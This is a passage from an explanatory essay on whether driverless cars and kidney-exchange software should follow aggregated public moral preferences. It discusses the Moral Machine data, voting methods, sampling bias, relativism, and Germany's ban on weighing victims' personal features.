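| 150° | 83% | 13% |
| 180° | 100% | 0% |

The minority always wins less than its 30% share, and it does worst when the groups disagree most. The one-attribute example corresponds to the last row.

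A skewed sample adds to the problem. If the groups are 120° apart and the minority is half as likely as the majority to be sampled, it makes up about 18% of the voters instead of 30%. The share of disputes it wins then falls from 21% to 10%.

Feffer and colleagues also consider voters who misreport their views to pull the average their way. When the groups are 60° apart, a 30% minority that exaggerates its differences could raise the share of disputes it wins from 28% to 42%, provided the majority stays honest. But the majority can also exaggerate, and because it is larger, it can always bring the average back to exactly what it wants. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority wins every dispute whenever the two sides reach a stable outcome, in which neither could gain by changing its report. If the groups are similar in size and almost completely opposed, no stable outcome exists.

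Strategic answers probably did little to distort the existing data, because the website was built to study how people choose, and Noothigattu and colleagues realised only afterwards that they could use the answers to automate decisions. The risk would be greater if a government announced that it would program cars from the results of an online vote. The percentages in the table are only illustrations, since people within real groups disagree and some combinations of attributes are more common than others in real crashes. Feffer and colleagues maintain that variation within groups would not remove the problem, though their proofs do not cover that case.

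The alternatives they discuss have their own drawbacks. Taking the median weight for each attribute would remove the incentive to lie in their two-group model, but the majority would win every dispute even if everyone was honest. Another method is to draw one person at random and follow that person's preferences. A 30% minority would get its way 30% of the time on average, and nobody would gain by lying. Economists have called such methods unattractive because they leave too much to chance and ignore everyone else's views. If a government drew one person for all cars instead of a new one for each crash, one group would get everything. Neither method makes the sample more representative. A person drawn at random from those who described themselves on the website would be male about 70% of the time.

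People could instead vote on moral principles. Kuilman, Andriamahery and colleagues (2023), in *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences*, checked how well each visitor's choices fitted six principles, such as saving the most human lives, saving the most years of life and protecting people who cross legally. They then gave each principle seats in an imaginary parliament of 100 members, in proportion to its support. One voting method they tried lets the largest bloc decide alone, so a bloc of 40 could overrule blocs of 35 and 25. They found that a points system, which lets members score an outcome zero when their principle does not settle the matter, seemed to work well on average. But the results depended heavily on how they had worded the principles.

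Researchers chose that wording, not the public. The principle about years of life treats every elderly person, even a 79-year-old, as a 60-year-old with 25 years left, while a child gets 75. Kuilman and colleagues also ignored sex, fitness and social status, because none of their principles depends on them. This removed some of the visitors' least defensible preferences before any vote. The parliament's voters were also an unusual group, since the analysis covers only the 51,122 people, about 4% of the visitors, who had answered all 13 dilemmas and had not come back to answer more.

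### Breaking ties between kidney patients

Some people who need a kidney have a relative or friend who is willing to donate but not a medical match. A kidney exchange lets such pairs swap donors. Software searches for the set of swaps that gives the most people a transplant, and sometimes several sets tie. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) used survey answers to break these ties.

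They first asked 100 MTurk workers to name four facts about patients that a kidney allocation policy should consider and four that it should not. Workers named age 80 times as something to consider and 10 times as something to ignore, but the instructions had mentioned age as an example, which probably raised the first figure. Habits such as drinking came next, followed by general health. This open question let people reject a criterion.

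In the second survey, another 289 workers chose between imaginary patients who were 30 or 70 years old, drank once a month or heavily before their diagnosis, and were otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission. Each worker judged all 28 possible pairs. The young, healthy, light drinker won 94% of the comparisons in which that patient appeared, and the old, heavy drinker with cancer won 6%. The researchers turned the choices into a score for each type of patient, using this model:

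P(patient A chosen over patient B) = score of A / (score of A + score of B)

The most popular patient type scored 1. A 30-year-old heavy drinker with no cancer scored 0.103, and a healthy 70-year-old who rarely drank scored 0.070. According to the model, workers would choose the young drinker about 60% of the time. But if the software could save only one of these two patients, it would choose the young drinker every time, so the workers' disagreement is lost, as it was with the averaged car.

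Freedman and colleagues simulated five years of daily matching 20 times. About 62% of pairs found a match with or without the survey scores. Although the scores only broke ties, they made the most popular type of patient nearly twice as likely to find a match as the least popular, when otherwise a patient's type made no difference. Almost all of the change affected pairs with hard-to-match blood types, such as those with a type O patient, because other pairs usually found a match anyway.

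The order of the scores mattered, but their exact sizes hardly did. When the researchers kept the order and made the gaps between scores tiny, they got nearly the same matches. This partly answers an objection from Noothigattu and colleagues, who point out that a patient whom people prefer 90% of the time is not nine times as valuable. It also means a skewed sample does harm only if it changes the order. No plausible sample would reverse the top and bottom types, but the 60:40 split between the young drinker and the healthy 70-year-old is less secure, because the workers' average age was 37 and the oldest was 70.

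Freedman and colleagues say that MTurk workers may not represent the public and that nobody should use the resulting scores in a real exchange. They would want patients, donors, surgeons and other hospital staff to take part. That would change the target population as well as the sample, from the public to the people the exchange affects.

### The argument in four premises

Neither prototype claims to prove that machines ought to obey surveys. Someone who wanted to argue for that would need something like the following:

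1. The sample represents the public.
2. The answers are people's considered judgments.
3. The method of combining the answers is fair.
4. The public's preference has authority over how the machine should act.

If all four are true, the machine should follow the combined answers. If one is false, the argument fails, however good the others are.

For a rule built from the Moral Machine's data, the first premise is false if "the public" means the adults of any country or of the world. The second is doubtful, because people change their answers to hard cases and often choose equal treatment when a survey offers it. The third depends on what counts as fair. Averaging can leave a minority with much less than its share of decisions, but so can an ordinary majority vote, which many people accept. Researchers could fix all three with a random sample, better questions, time for discussion and a different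 method of combining the answers.

### Does public preference have authority?

No survey can establish the fourth premise, because asking people whether their preferences should count would assume the answer. The best reason to accept it is that somebody has to decide. Pölzler (2021) observed in *The Relativistic Car* that driverless cars had carried passengers in Phoenix for more than a year, although no law covered whom they should hit in an unavoidable crash. Where no law applies, the manufacturer decides, and its engineers have no obvious right to choose for the people crossing the road.

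One objection is that some rights should hold even when most people would rather ignore them. Pölzler imagines a society that wants cars to save white people before people of colour. A perfect survey would only show how many people held this outrageous view. Defenders of surveys can reply that public preference should operate within limits, as in the system by Noothigattu and colleagues, which uses voters' preferences only when the law does not settle the case. This reply is sensible, but it requires someone other than the survey's respondents to set the limits.

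A moral relativist can challenge the objection. In the simple version of relativism that Pölzler examines, an act is right in a society if most of its members believe it is right. A survey of their moral beliefs would then also show what cars ought to do there. He offers two arguments for taking this view seriously. First, cultures disagree widely about morality, and he finds it easier to believe that each has its own moral truth than that whole cultures are mistaken. Second, in some studies, many ordinary people said that both sides of a moral disagreement could be right. He does not claim that relativism is true, and he finds versions with some universal limits more plausible, such as one that forbids cars in any society from always favouring men or white people.

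Relativism would make good sampling more important. If majority belief decides what is right, a survey that misidentifies the majority belief also gives the wrong answer to the moral question, whereas it would only be poor evidence if moral truth did not depend on opinion. Relativists also have to explain which group counts as a society, how large a majority must be and whether a quick reaction counts as a belief.

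Pölzler suggests that a car driving from Russia into China should then give less weight to saving a boy who is crossing on red, because the Moral Machine's visitors from Eastern countries favoured the young less strongly. But most choices in every country spared the young. Majorities in Russia and China would disagree about the boy only if the weaker Chinese preference for the young let the red light outweigh his age, and the published national averages do not show whether it does.

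Critics of crowdsourcing often want experts to have more influence. Tolmeijer, Arpatzoglou and colleagues (2023), in *Trolleys, crashes, and perception*, endorse the view that policymakers should consider lay preferences only alongside expert insight, and only after the preferences have been screened for bias and checked for coherence. Experts can correct mistakes of fact. Freedman and colleagues would let whoever ranks kidney patients ask a doctor about the outlook for someone whose skin cancer is in remission, but they doubt that medical training helps anyone judge whether a patient with small children should come first. Ethicists know the arguments about such questions better than most people, but they disagree with each other, which is why Noothigattu and colleagues turned to the public.

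Public acceptance is a more practical reason to consider people's moral preferences. Pölzler expects people to adopt driverless cars sooner if the cars behave as they think right, and because human error causes most road accidents, faster adoption could save many lives. This argument treats public opinion as a constraint on planners and gives it no moral authority. It can even favour a rule that people think is wrong. The MTurk workers whom Bonnefon and colleagues surveyed thought it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than ten pedestrians, but they preferred to buy a car that protected its passengers. A manufacturer that cared only about acceptance would therefore build cars that protect their passengers, even at the expense of more pedestrians.

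Current opinion may also be a poor guide to what people will accept later, since people tend to view driverless cars more favourably once they have experienced them. Tolmeijer and colleagues do not expect agreement on the right behaviour and recommend asking which behaviour is unacceptable. That question fits the argument from acceptance better than a forced choice does, because a person might save the child in a dilemma and still tolerate a car that ignores age.

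### Germany's ban on weighing personal features

In 2017 an ethics commission appointed by the German transport minister published rules for automated driving. It prohibited cars from distinguishing between potential victims by personal features such as age or sex, but accepted that programming cars to reduce the number of people injured may be justifiable. Moral Machine visitors' preference for saving more lives is compatible with these rules, but their preference for saving the young is not.

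Awad and colleagues discussed the conflict when they published the Moral Machine results. They wrote that policymakers need not follow public opinion by letting cars favour children, but warned that a government that refuses will have to explain why and will face a backlash when a car kills a child. Their argument was therefore about public acceptance, and they did not claim that the majority had the authority to overrule the commission.

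The conflict may be smaller than it looks. When Bigman and Gray gave Americans and Britons the option to treat people of different ages equally, which is what the commission required, most chose it. A random sample of Germans given the same option might well support the ban. If they did not, supporters of the ban could still argue that it protects people like Ruth from this kind of vote.

Pölzler reports that Udo Di Fabio, the former constitutional judge who led the commission, also feared that China might program cars to spare people with high social-credit scores if each country set its own rules. These scores reward behaviour the authorities approve of. Pölzler thinks that sparing people on this basis would go against the interests of most people in any society, so it would misuse public preference rather than follow it. But a government that controls the survey could claim public support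 that does not exist, and this would be easier if nobody outside could check the sample.

Later rules have kept the ban. A 2021 German law prohibits an autonomous vehicle's accident-avoidance system from weighing human lives by personal characteristics when it cannot avoid endangering someone. The European Union adopted a similar requirement in 2022 as a condition for approving fully automated vehicles.

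Neither rule settles what a car should do when it must hit either the child or the old woman. The car could stay in its lane, as Ruth wants, or choose at random, and neither option involves weighing their ages. A government could ask a representative sample of people which of the two options they prefer, without asking whose life matters more.
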